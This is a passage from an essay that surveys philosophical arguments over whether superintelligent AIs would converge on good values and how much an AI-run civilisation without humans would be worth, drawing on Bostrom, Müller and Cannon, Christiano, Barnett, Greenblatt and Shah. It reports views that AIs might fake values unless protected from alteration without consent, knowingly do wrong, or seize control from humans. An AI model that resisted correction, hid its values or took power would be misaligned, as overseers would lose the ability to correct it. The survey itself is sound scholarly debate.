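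Ordinary internalism is also too weak to support the argument. On this view, a moral judgement supplies *some* motivation, but the argument requires enough to outweigh everything else the AI wants. If an AI values a new reservoir at 50, and its judgement that flooding the valley is wrong takes off 2, it will still build the reservoir. Bostrom can therefore say that his orthogonality thesis does not depend on Hume being right. Yudkowsky goes further and, in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, lists "moral internalism is false" as part of the thesis.

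Even if moral beliefs *do* motivate those who hold them, people might prefer not to learn moral facts that would turn them against their own interests, as Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) observes. An AI could do the same, for a reason Häggström describes. An AI that makes paperclips and considers protecting ecosystems instead can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. By that standard, it should nearly always keep the goal it has.

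Häggström gives one exception, in which an AI would choose to change its final goal. A stronger AI threatens to destroy a paperclip-making AI and every paperclip it can find, but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the weaker AI rewrites its goal to care about ecosystems. The weaker AI accepts, without having learned anything about ethics. Häggström admits that his reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips, which contradicts the Tall Order.

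### General intelligence and moral reflection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think pessimists use "intelligence" in two senses. A system with purely instrumental intelligence finds means to whatever end its makers give it. Such a system could have any goal, but it would consider only its given task, as a Go program considers only moves on the board. To escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back and ask what problem it is really facing. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who carries out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Humans who can step back like this also reconsider their goals, and they see no reason why a superintelligence wouldn't.

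Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved Go program. Pessimists accept that the program could think of winning by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, but not that it could think some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

Häggström replies that the program can consider both thoughts and may reject the second because it is false. Greater intelligence doesn't make anyone more likely to believe a false claim, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If the program measures importance only in games won, nothing is more important than winning. If "important" refers to something else, such as the total balance of pleasure over suffering, the program can agree that killing everyone would reduce that balance and still do it. So the argument depends on whether recognizing what is important in this sense would motivate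 the program.

Müller and Cannon have good grounds for saying that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, which counts against the view that intelligent agents never do so. But when people give up a goal for moral reasons, they usually appeal to something else they already care about. A hunter who decides out of pity not to shoot, for example, must already be capable of pity. Müller and Cannon accept that an AI might have moral insight without moral motivation, though they say that anyone who relies on this possibility must argue for it. They conclude that the standard argument for existential risk is unsound, but this falls well short of showing that AIs would be good.

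Sekatskaya (2026), who is sympathetic to moral realism, compares moral truths in *Against Coercion* to theorems that humans, aliens and AIs could all prove. But she also holds that free agents can break moral laws they recognise, since praise and blame would otherwise make no sense. An AI might therefore depart from human values even where humans had got morality right, by knowingly doing wrong.

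Even if the Tall Order holds, the result could still be terrible for people. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example of a universe in which pleasure is the only good. A superintelligence acting on this truth would turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human bodies would be an inefficient use of that matter. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the Milky Way is set aside for humans and nearly everything else is used to maximize pleasure. Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome.

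Häggström also describes a middle position, which he credits to Stuart Armstrong. If orthogonality is right, an AI that reflects on its goals could settle on almost any goal, whereas if the Tall Order holds, it could settle on only one. The middle position is that there might be a handful of such goals, and that an AI whose goals start near one of them would end up adopting it. People would then have less choice over an AI's final values than pessimists suppose, but they could still try to start it near a good set. This idea is more modest than moral realism and easier to believe.

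### Cooperation and its limits

Evolution offers a reason to expect a few common resting places:

1. Agents that live among others usually do better by cooperating than by fighting.
2. Societies therefore tend to develop norms that protect cooperation, whatever their members are made of.
3. AIs will live in societies of this kind.

Sekatskaya concludes that AIs will come to hold norms much like human morality. She compares this to sharks and dolphins, which separately evolved streamlined bodies. A group whose members freely kill one another tends to die out, so any social species should develop a rule against killing within the group. She thinks AIs also have a head start, because they absorb moral patterns from human writing and their developers train them to cooperate.

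Her conclusion holds only if cooperation remains mutually beneficial. An invented example shows how much this excludes. Two AIs each gain 10 a year from trade. Either could seize the other's property for a single gain of 30, but that would end the trade, so neither benefits from theft if both expect to trade for more than three years. If one party is instead a human town whose work the AI can do more cheaply itself, the AI might gain only 0.1 a year from trade. The trade would then have to last 300 years to be worth as much as the theft. The AI's motives are the same in both cases, but the town is less useful to it than another AI.

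A defender could say that other AIs might avoid a partner they had seen rob the weak, though this depends on those AIs caring how others treat the weak. An AI that expects to meet stronger AIs one day might also support a rule that protects weaker parties, as a kind of insurance, but an AI confident that it would remain the most powerful would not have this reason. Bostrom, in a passage that *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* quotes, grants that an intelligent social species might care about loyalty and reputation, but says that an artificial mind need not care about these things for their own sake.

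*Convergence and Compromise* similarly argues that much human progress came from groups winning better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can't do this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Designers might also create digital minds that never complain about their servitude, and people who don't exist yet can't object to never being born. A norm that arises because each party can make trouble for the others therefore doesn't protect any of these groups.

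Sekatskaya argues that AIs would keep caring about humans after they stopped needing them. She imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop people from caring about babies and might even make people enjoy killing them. Decent people would refuse it even for a reward, because they care about babies now. An AI that controlled its own servers could take the digital equivalent by deleting its moral sense, but it would also refuse if it wholeheartedly identified with its moral values.

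That seems right, but an agent can refuse to change bad values for the same reason. A paperclip maximiser would turn down an empathy pill. The thought experiment shows how good values could last, but not how an AI would get them. Sekatskaya also thinks AIs will fake such values unless they have legal rights, including protection against being altered without their consent. That protection would also preserve any mistake developers had already made.

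### Values that come from self-maintenance

Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, published in August 2026, traces values to the fact that living things must constantly maintain themselves or die. An animal that spits out a bitter berry, for example, avoids being poisoned and so weeded out by natural selection. Language models have no body to maintain, and they take their goals from users' prompts. Heylighen concludes that they lack the drives for survival and dominance that would make them dangerous, and that they absorb human values along with human knowledge.

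This is a reasonable description of a chatbot waiting for a question. It applies less well to AIs that run a civilisation, because they would have to keep their own power stations and factories going. Under Heylighen's own theory, selection should then favour values that help the AIs maintain themselves. Prompts also don't always come from people, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

Heylighen's point about AIs absorbing human values is stronger, since a system that has learned from billions of human sentences is not a random draw from all possible minds. But a system can know what people value without valuing it, and human writing contains a lot of cruelty. Any good values absorbed this way would also come from people, so AIs would hardly have found them on their own.

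He also argues that no computer could calculate a realistic measure of value over all the outcomes an AI might face. If so, no AI can be a perfect maximiser. But an AI might not need to be one to take power, since human conquerors have done so using rules of thumb.

### Whether reflection would bring agents together

A third hope is that powerful agents will think hard about their values with superhuman help, and that enough of them will come to want what is really best. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill examine this hope mainly for human societies. They doubt that most people would converge on the right values and act on them, even under good conditions.

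Some argue that people's present agreement is weak evidence that their values would converge, because they mostly agree about things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. Their values could still diverge later, just as two walkers who set out from the same spot are close together after 10 metres but may be far apart after 100 miles. If moral realism is true, people may find the correct view so alien that they ignore it. If moral realism is false, nothing guarantees that different people will reach the same view through reflection. Even two utilitarians who agreed about the best pleasures might disagree about which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently.

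The essay then considers three possibilities: almost no agents with different starting preferences would converge, humans would converge with one another but not with AIs or aliens, or a fair share of humans, AIs and aliens would all reach the same view. Forethought thinks the second is the least likely, although many people believe it. Shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to one narrow target, so if humans do reach it, something else must be guiding them. That could be the strength of the arguments or the way good experiences feel, and it might guide AIs too.

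That is a serious challenge to anyone who trusts human reflection and distrusts AI reflection, but it doesn't show that the two are equally reliable. Forethought asks who would reach more than half of the best feasible value. Two people who both fall short of that may still agree that torture is bad and joy is good, while an AI may not. The way good experiences feel can also guide an AI only if it has experiences.

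### Bargaining for a good future

Agents that never agree on values might still trade. Suppose most people would be content with a pleasant society in the Milky Way, while a minority wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could keep this galaxy and leave the rest of the universe to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they want. Forethought considers this a more realistic path to a mostly great future than general agreement. Mainly because of arguments like these, MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5 to 10 per cent of what it might be, up from less than 1 per cent.

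The example works because the majority's wants are easy to satisfy. If both sides always want more resources, one side can gain a galaxy only at the other's expense. They can sometimes find a use that suits both, such as creating beings who are both blissful and wise. But two groups who want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have little to offer each other, however similar their religions look from outside.

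People might spend more on others as they get richer, if they satisfy their personal wants first. The record so far is discouraging, because Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires could draw about $800 billion a year from their fortunes but give away only about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that. An AI might also have no easily satisfied wants.

Forethought list several ways in which bargaining could fail:

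- One side may threaten to create things the other hates. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can demand resources from him in return for not mistreating them.
- A few agents may hold all the power, so that nobody with the right values has anything to bargain with.
- A majority may ban something that only a minority values, even if that thing matters most.
- The parties may bargain too late, after they have become so rich that they only want more galaxies.

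Threats could do the most damage. Suppose 1 per cent of all resources goes into carrying them out and the other 99 per cent produces happiness. If suffering counts 100 times as much as happiness, the total is 99 minus 100, which is slightly worse than nothing.

Bargaining also can't supply values that no party holds. Forethought's hopeful case assumes that at least one person in a million comes to hold the correct moral view and acts on it. In a future run by AIs, at least one AI with its own resources would have to hold that view and act on it, or people would have to keep enough power to bargain for themselves.

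### Norms from elsewhere in the cosmos

An AI might also adopt norms shared by other powerful beings. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) argues that human civilisation probably exists within a "cosmic host", meaning the beings with the greatest influence at the largest scale. These might be alien superintelligences, gods, or the operators of a simulation in which people live. They might share norms, either because advanced civilisations develop in similar ways or because they coordinate. Civilisations too far apart to communicate could coordinate by predicting one another's choices. A superintelligence would be better than humans at working out these norms and the reasons to follow them, so it might become what Bostrom calls a good cosmic citizen.

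Bostrom separates prudent reasons for obeying from moral ones. A superintelligence that expected rewards or punishments would probably comply. If the reasons were moral, he says, compliance might depend on whether it had moral motivations of its own. The realist argument has the same gap. An AI has a prudent reason to behave well while it doesn't know whether stronger beings will judge it, but it may lose that reason as it learns more about its situation.

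*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critique from early 2026, lists five assumptions this argument depends on. Advanced civilisations must be rational, some must be able to coordinate, and they must have stable preferences about the cosmos. Some of those preferences must give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 17 per cent. The critique also distinguishes a norm, which the parties uphold among themselves, from a rule that a stronger party imposes with almost no effort. An AI that obeyed only imposed rules would be acting as a subject of the stronger party, and might treat anyone under its own power however it liked.

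Cosmic norms might not favour humans either. Bostrom suggests that the host might care most about whether a new AI is cooperative and content with limited resources, and that building such an AI could be easier than fully aligning one with human wishes. If most members of the host were AIs that their makers had failed to align, and such failures usually led to the same goal, they might even prefer that humans fail too.

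### What would turn these hopes into evidence

AI systems with very different origins would provide strong evidence for moral realism if they reached the same moral view and acted on it although this set back their original goals and they had no reason to think anyone was watching. Present language models are poorly suited to this test because they have all learned from human writing, and developers have trained most of them to sound decent. Their similar training would be the simplest explanation for any moral agreement among them.

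The cooperation argument would gain support if AIs in simulated societies developed norms that protected members who could not reward or punish the others, and kept those norms once they were sure they would never be weak themselves. Researchers would have to rule out that the AIs were copying human rules.

If reflection leads to convergence, AIs that begin with different values should move closer together as they think for longer. *What can we say about the cosmic host* reports early tests that are weak evidence against this. Different families of language models settled on different positions, and they tended to keep humans at the centre even when the tester gave them principles meant to shift that view. An argument from bargaining would also require AIs that already held some good values and controlled resources, and a way to stop even the strongest party from using threats. An argument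 from cosmic norms would require evidence of the civilisations that are supposed to hold them, and nobody has found any.

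## How much a civilisation of AIs without humans would be worth

AIs might lead lives that go well even if they never share human morality. If they are moral patients, those lives could make their civilisation valuable even without humans. Its value would depend mainly on whether the AIs were conscious and what they did with the resources they controlled.

### Replacing humanity on purpose

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that humanity should arrange its own extinction to make room for artificial beings with better lives. He assumes that people will be able to build minds with any morally relevant trait that natural minds have, including consciousness, love and insight. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, prejudice and ageing.

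Shiller's moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, is that if people can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations with comparatively little sacrifice, they should, even if doing so changes who will exist. He argues for it from a case of harm. Most people agree that it would be wrong to heat the planet for a small gain today. But a different climate policy would lead different people to meet and have children, so those who suffer in the hotter world would not have existed without the bad policy. If the policy is wrong, then, the reason can't be that it made those particular people worse off. If the reason is that it leads to a future with less wellbeing when a better one was available, the same reason counts against passing up a large improvement.

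A human life uses food, land and energy that could sustain artificial lives instead. If, to use invented figures, the resources one person needs could support four AIs, each with a life twice as good, then replacing that person's descendants with AIs would produce eight times as much wellbeing. Shiller rules out force and suicide. Instead, each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial successors for company. He leaves open whether people are obliged to do this, and says only that it would be "the good and decent thing".

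He considers three objections:

- Imperfections may give human lives their depth. Shiller replies that designers could give artificial beings whatever imperfections are good for them, and that it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount of misery.
- Medicine might perfect humans instead. He answers that nobody designed the human body to be easy to repair, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of resources.
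- Humans add to the diversity of the world. He thinks artificial beings could be more varied, and that a small number of humans could remain for diversity's sake.

The last reply weakens the case for extinction more than Shiller allows. People and AIs would compete for land on a crowded planet, but successors with billions of galaxies within reach could leave the whole solar system to humanity and give up almost nothing. Even a slight reason to keep people around could outweigh a loss that small. Most of the argument still supports creating flourishing AIs as well as people.

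It also assumes that the designers succeed. Shiller's successors are wise and caring because their designers chose to make them so, which means they are aligned. Shiller suggests that a sceptic could deny that we can create or recognise such minds, argue that something in humans is irreplaceable, or hold that we owe little to future generations. But a person could accept his argument and still fear an AI takeover, because the AIs that took over might be nothing like the ones he describes.

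### Good successors and automated corporations

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, asked in a 2018 essay whether an AI could be a good successor without being aligned. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and the aligned AI's future is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor has to do at least nine-tenths as well as an aligned AI. This standard is demanding, because a civilisation worth half as much as the aligned one would fail it, even though it could contain more happiness than Earth has ever seen.

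*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a commentary on the essay, points out that much of the essay rests on the distinction between an AI whose preferences are morally desirable and an AI that is a moral patient. An AI can meet either description without meeting the other. A conscious AI capable of suffering might want to fill the galaxies with something worthless, while an unconscious AI might build a world full of happy people. Christiano worries that people who rightly argue for treating AIs well will end up approving of whatever AIs want. He thinks an AI's preferences matter far more for the long-run future than its own experiences, because its preferences determine what happens to everything else.

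Many people feel that we should be glad for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do, as parents often are for their children. Christiano replies that it would be just as accurate to compare AIs to the corporations we create. He imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of some strange equivalent of profit. This might be valuable in itself, but he sees no obvious reason to think so. Developers will also be able to make AIs that are very good at *seeming* to deserve sympathy. The automated PepsiCo might then seem more human than humans, and anyone who doubted it would look like a moral monster. He also recognises the opposite danger, that people will be cruel to AIs that really deserve sympathy.

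He acknowledges that neither comparison settles much. A real corporation has employees who enjoy some of their work and spend their wages on things they like. An automated one might have no such people, or it might have billions of conscious workers whose lives went well even though the company never aimed for that.

### Changing places with a simulated civilisation

Christiano does think that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and he offers a deliberately outlandish example:

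1. People simulate a planet like Earth, and keep restarting the simulation until evolution produces an intelligent species with a civilisation.
2. They wait until that civilisation is slightly less mature than our own.
3. They show its inhabitants the real world and hand over control.

The AIs would live in computers, perhaps at a thousand times human speed, and no ecological disaster could kill them. If they built AIs of their own, they would have an easier time aligning them than humans would, since they could think about as fast as their creations. Nobody would have given them human values, but their history would be a lot like ours.

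Christiano would trust them partly because of the golden rule. He wants to help people who can never repay him, largely because he would want their help if the positions were reversed, and he feels much the same about aliens. Suppose every civilisation that faced a 10 per cent risk of extinction from AI handed its world to a simulated civilisation instead. Each would give up its home and receive another inside somebody else's simulation, which seems better for everyone than taking the risk.

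The obvious flaw is that selfish civilisations would keep their own worlds and accept new ones as well. Christiano proposes testing the simulated species first and releasing it only if it would have made the same offer to others. If one civilisation in ten passes the test, the search requires ten times the resources. He adds that people have a selfish reason to take part, because they can't be sure that they aren't in such a simulation themselves, with somebody judging whether they are generous enough to release.

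The test is hard to carry out. A civilisation that would hand its world to anyone is no better as a successor than a random one, so the simulators need to know how carefully it would choose its own successor, which depends on how carefully that successor would choose, and so on. They also can't simply watch the simulated civilisation choose, because it would need to run its own enormous simulations to decide. Christiano thinks the simulators could get round this by rerunning evolution many times and watching how individuals and groups behave when they believe they face the choice. This might work if the inhabitants never suspected they were in a simulation.

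Nobody builds AI like this, and a language model trained on text has no such evolutionary history, so the example is of little use for judging the AIs people are likely to get. But it makes it hard to argue that *no* unaligned AI could be a good successor. If a civilisation with a history like ours is acceptable, it would be odd if it became unacceptable because its planet was 10 per cent smaller or its evolution a little faster. As minds become less like ours, at some point they stop being acceptable successors, and Christiano thought in 2018 that where that point lies might be the most important question in moral philosophy.

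When he forced himself to guess, he estimated that good unaligned successors could recover 25 per cent of the expected value lost by failing to build aligned AI. He added that more thought might move the figure to 0 or above 90 per cent. He still much preferred alignment because of its option value, which is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. People with an aligned AI can decide later to create a different kind of successor, but they can't take the universe back once they have handed it over.

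### What a successor would need

In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander says he can imagine futures that would put him on either side of that dispute. In one, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember humans fondly, argue over politics and make art that people could not understand. In the other, an unconscious paperclip maximiser kills everybody and destroys all records of human history because they contain atoms it can use. He expects the default outcome to fall between these two, and lists traits that would make him more willing to accept it.

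| Trait | Why an AI successor might lack it |
|---|---|
| Consciousness | Perhaps only a few useful ways of processing information produce it, and present AIs have nothing like human brain waves |
| Separate individuals | Many copies of one model might work together more like a hive mind than a nation |
| Art and music | These may come from a drive to impress others, or from accidents in the design of the human brain |
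| Science and philosophy | A paperclip maximiser would study physics to make better machines, but would have no interest in philosophy |

A total utilitarian who cares only about experience would need few of the items on this list, while people who also value knowledge or achievement would need more. Individuality matters on almost any view because it affects how many beings there are to benefit.

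Some people hope to keep a human share in the future by merging with AI. Scott Alexander doubts this will work in Astral Codex Ten. He compares it to implanting swords in people's arms, which surgeons could do but nobody wants, and says that joining a brain to an AI would mean rewiring almost the whole brain. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program playing alone. After that, the human had nothing to add. If cyborgs have a similar period of advantage, Alexander expects it to end before anyone has the technology to make them.

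He would object to a successor that took over by force even if it had every trait on the list, just as he would object to cultured aliens who planned to kill everyone for Earth's resources. His objection is about rights, and it applies however valuable the aliens' civilisation might be.

### A utilitarian case for indifference

In April 2024 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that total utilitarians have only weak reasons to prefer aligned AIs to unaligned ones. Unlike an asteroid that killed everyone, unaligned AIs that did so would probably build a civilisation afterwards, and its members' wellbeing would count as much as anyone's. So the familiar utilitarian argument for putting the prevention of extinction above almost everything else does not automatically apply to AI. Making an AI want what humans want does not in itself help either, because an AI that satisfies some other preference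 may be just as well off. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has attacked this indifference between aligned and unaligned AIs.

Alignment would still matter to a total utilitarian if it led to more conscious beings or happier ones. Barnett sees little reason to think that aligned AIs are more likely to be conscious than unaligned ones. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If so, consciousness has evolved more than once and is probably not a rare accident. Most theories explain consciousness by the way a mind processes information, and machines could process information that way too. Strange goals would not prevent an AI from feeling satisfaction. It might get the same real satisfaction from making a paperclip that a person can get from owning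 a luxury watch.

A more promising suggestion is that some humans want to fill the universe with happy beings, and AIs that share human preferences would help them do it. Barnett thinks this is also weak, because few humans are total utilitarians. Most of the conscious beings that people deliberately bring into existence are animals raised for food. People usually want to leave wild habitats alone rather than intervene to help the animals there. As far as he knows, no country has tried to raise its birth rate by the drastic measures a strict total utilitarian might recommend. Most people want comfort and wealth for themselves and their families. If alignment gives a small human population enormous incomes, total welfare might be lower than if a vast population of AIs each had a modest income.

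Barnett expects unaligned AIs to share many human moral concepts, even if they weigh them differently, because they will also have learned from human writing. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he says he is as happy to give such AIs some control of the future as he would be to give it to human children. The comparison assumes that training does roughly the same for an AI as growing up among people does for a child, though he accepts that knowing a moral concept is different from caring about it.

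One reader proposed that utilitarians should keep humans in charge to preserve option value. Barnett answered that option value matters only to people who expect humans to choose well. The present generation will die and hand the world to another anyway, and that generation may also have different values.

He concluded that alignment is plausibly about neutral by total utilitarian standards, and put the chance that it does net harm by those standards above 30 per cent, perhaps above 40. He favours alignment work anyway, because aligned AIs would protect and enrich people who are alive now. (In 2025 he also argued against delaying AI.)

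### By-products and deliberate creation

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that most of this argument was about wellbeing that arises by accident, which he thinks would be tiny compared with what agents could create if they tried. Barnett had suggested that the makers of aligned AIs will build conscious ones only when those are the most efficient at producing what people want to buy. By Barnett's reasoning, the same would hold for unaligned AIs, so both futures would contain about the same amount of consciousness.

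Suppose that a civilisation has 100 computers. It uses 99 for ordinary business, and the minds on each of these happen to enjoy 1 unit of wellbeing between them. An idealistic group uses the last computer to create the best lives it can, and produces 1,000 units. In this invented example, a group with 1 per cent of the resources supplies about 91 per cent of the wellbeing. If the real ratio is anything like this, the comparison between humans and AIs depends on which are more likely to include such a group, and on how good its idea of a good life is. Greenblatt guesses that even two agents with the same computing power who both want to create good experiences could easily differ a hundredfold in how much they achieve by the standards of one of them.

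Greenblatt expects people to do better than AIs here. Some humans already want to reflect on their values and do good on a large scale, and in future they may have millions of years and far cleverer advisers. They might also buy computing power cheaply while everyone else competes for land on Earth or the best-looking stars. He says the richest people already devote large fractions of their wealth to what they call altruism, although Forethought estimates that billionaires give away only about 6 per cent of what they could. He thinks thoughtful humans will tend to converge on views like his, whereas present training methods give AIs "messed up" values that are complicated and oddly specific. He offered these points as considerations, and said they did not make a clear and strong case that unaligned AI would be less valuable.

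Barnett replied that Greenblatt was underrating consumption, by which Barnett meant everything agents do to satisfy their preferences, including the wish to be happy. An AI that uses a lot of computing power to give itself bliss adds as much to the total as an altruist who gives the same bliss to someone else. So agents can deliberately pursue wellbeing even in a civilisation of egoists. Barnett also said his argument did not depend on AI workers' feelings being the main source of value.

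Barnett is right that the motive makes no difference to the total. But Greenblatt replied that selfish agents have little reason to create additional happy beings, and that ten billion people who care only about themselves would use the universe very inefficiently. He also suspects that AIs trained by current methods will care about achieving results in the world, not about having pleasant experiences. Barnett can accept the point about ten billion humans, since it is one of his own reasons for thinking a larger population of AIs might do better. The suspicion about what AIs want is more damaging to his argument, because selfish AIs will fill the universe with happiness only if they want happiness for themselves and there are a great many of them.

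Greenblatt seems right on the central point that people get much more of almost anything when somebody is trying to produce it. But he prefers humans because he expects enough of them to come to want the right things, and Forethought has serious doubts about that. Greenblatt also noticed that if Barnett is right, indifference between humans and unaligned AIs is a strange conclusion. If both would waste nearly everything, there is an enormous amount to gain by handing the future to a carefully designed successor with better values than either. That would bring the utilitarian back to something like Shiller's proposal.

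### A million value systems

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defended human control with a simple model. In it, a million value systems are compatible with humanity's general moral concepts. Humans hold a random 1,000 of them, AIs hold another random 1,000, and whichever group is in charge divides its resources equally among its systems. A utilitarian knows for certain only that utilitarianism is among the human systems.

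Under human control, utilitarianism gets 1/1,000 of the resources. Under AI control, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the AIs hold it at all, and if they do, it gets 1/1,000. Its expected share is therefore

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,

which is a thousand times smaller.

Utilitarianism's expected share under AI control is a millionth, however many systems the AIs hold. If they held just one, utilitarianism would have a one-in-a-million chance of getting everything, and if they held all million, it would be sure of a millionth. The human advantage does depend on how many systems humans hold. If they held 100,000, utilitarianism would get 1/100,000 under human control, only ten times its expected share under AI control.

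Shah used the model to show why people, whatever their values, should be reluctant to swap them for a random draw. But AIs that learn from human text don't draw their values at random. The table therefore uses a version of the model in which the AIs copy some of their 1,000 systems from the human ones, chosen at random, and take the rest from outside the human set.

| Systems the AIs copy from humans | Chance that utilitarianism is among them | Its expected share | Human advantage |
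|---|---|---|---|
| None, with all 1,000 drawn from the full million | 1 in 1,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 1,000 times |
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 1/100,000 | 100 times |
| 500 | 1 in 2 | 1/2,000 | 2 times |
| All 1,000 | Certain | 1/1,000 | None |

So the model strongly favours humans only if AIs inherit very little from them. It also counts every other value system as worthless to a utilitarian, although many would produce some happiness as a side effect.

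Barnett objected that human generations also replace the values of earlier ones. Utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural force 500 years ago, so someone who fears leaving the future to beings with new values should fear leaving it to human grandchildren as well. Shah agreed that it would be bad if a future generation saw glory only in war and enslaving its enemies. But he expected his values to resemble those of future humans more than those of unaligned AIs, because he shares more background with humans. He was relaxed about genetically engineered people and digital copies of human brains for the same reason.

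Barnett also argued that many kinds of conscious beings might come to care about everyone's wellbeing, because "create lots of good experiences" is a simple aim. Different civilisations might all build pyramids for the same reason, since a pyramid is a simple shape. Humans are not very utilitarian, he argued, so there is no reason to think they are more utilitarian than other beings would be, and AIs could easily match or exceed them.

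Shah responded by asking why any human is a utilitarian. He thought the idea's simplicity was probably part of the reason, but that humans' empathy and capacity for pleasure and pain must matter too. If AIs lack these, they are less likely to care about other minds. Barnett thought that AIs would probably have feelings, and would at least find it useful to understand other people's. He also suggested that humans who share others' emotions less strongly do not seem to be less utilitarian. Shah replied that nearly all of those humans still have *some* empathy, so we can learn little from them about minds that have none. When Barnett said that AIs might lack intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism, such as a love of wilderness, Shah pointed out that they might equally lack the intuitions that support it, in which case they would not be utilitarians.

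Shah has the stronger argument, because we can expect AIs to share human concern only if they share its causes, and not just the concept. But this shows only the direction of the difference, not its size. Shah also accepted that alignment could plausibly be harmful by total utilitarian standards.

Part of their disagreement was about which AIs they had in mind. Barnett used "unaligned" to mean AIs that do not share human preferences exactly but are still docile and useful, like an employee who would rather be doing something else. He regarded such AIs as the realistic default because engineers would keep training AIs with human feedback even if every alignment researcher quit. Shah said this sounded like a world in which alignment had gone fairly well. Barnett's case is more persuasive for a gradual handover to docile AIs than for a takeover, since such AIs would be unlikely to seize the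 world.

### When nobody knows whether the AIs are conscious

If only experience has value, an unconscious civilisation is worth nothing in itself. Uncertainty about whether AIs are conscious therefore lowers the expected value of a civilisation of AIs. Suppose that such a civilisation would be as good as a human-directed one if the AIs were conscious, and that there is a 70 per cent chance that they are. Its expected value is then 70 per cent of the human one's. Barnett's answer to this objection was that AIs might also get more wellbeing than humans do from each unit of matter or energy. If they got one and a half times as much, the expected value would be 0.7 × 1.5, or 105 per cent of the human figure. If the chance of consciousness were only 20 per cent, they would need to get five times as much to match the human figure.

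Shah doubts that the evidence from octopuses carries over to AI. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain, and pleasure and pain may have evolved to manage that. When engineers train a neural network, a separate procedure measures its errors and adjusts it, and the network never receives the error score as an input it could feel. Shah said there was perhaps a 20 per cent chance that something like this is right, and called the number very made-up.

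The simple discount leaves out the possibility that a human-directed future would also consist mostly of digital minds. If machines can't be conscious, that future loses value too. In the invented example below, there is an even chance that digital minds can be conscious. If they can't, people find this out and settle space with living beings instead, at greater expense.

| Who directs the future | Digital minds can be conscious | They cannot | Expected value |
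|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| AIs | 40 | 0 | 20 |

Someone sure that machines can be conscious would rate the AI future at 80 per cent of the human one, and the doubt lowers this to 67 per cent, not to 40. But if people would mistakenly fill space with unconscious machines, the human future would be worth 0 instead of 10 in the case where machines cannot be conscious. Its expected value would then be 25, and the AI future would again be worth 80 per cent as much. Doubt about machine consciousness therefore favours the human future only to the extent that people would discover the truth and act on it.

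Some AI designs may be conscious and others not. AIs that cared about experience could investigate which designs are conscious and build those, even if they were unconscious themselves. Conscious AIs that didn't care might replace themselves with unconscious ones that worked faster. This supports Christiano's view that an AI's goals matter more than its feelings.

Other utilitarians care about whether beings get what they want, and on their view an unconscious AI with real preferences might matter morally. Barnett notes that this makes it even harder to dismiss an AI civilisation as worthless. But these utilitarians have to say what counts as a preference, and whether an automated PepsiCo that wants profit is better off for getting it.

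A small chance that an AI is conscious may be enough to settle how we should treat it, but that is a different question from how much a civilisation of AIs would be worth. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) hold that an AI merits moral consideration if there is a non-negligible probability that it is a moral patient. They also point out that creating an advanced AI takes vastly more computing power than running it, so companies could make huge numbers of copies soon after the first. Suppose a billion copies of one design have a 1 per cent chance of being conscious. The expected number of conscious beings is ten million, but because the copies are all alike, the true number is almost certainly either a billion or zero. The chance that they are conscious is a good reason not to mistreat them, but if we left the universe to them, there would be a 99 per cent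 chance that nobody was there to enjoy it.

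## Whether AI rule could be worse than no civilisation at all

An unconscious AI civilisation would contain nobody who could enjoy the universe or suffer in it. If an AI turned every galaxy it could reach into inert paperclips, a vast amount of possible good would never happen, but the result would be no worse in itself than empty space. AI rule would be worse than no civilisation only if it added something bad or prevented something good that would otherwise have happened.

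When people argue that AI rule could be worse than no civilisation at all, the reason is nearly always suffering. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of an outcome with severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than Earth has seen in its history. Such an outcome need not be bad overall. The paper cites an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a trillion of these lived in agony, that would be ten trillion minds, over a thousand times the number of people alive today. A total utilitarian might still think the outcome very good if the rest were happy, but someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for such agony would prefer that the star had no minds at all.

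### Pain as a way to manage workers

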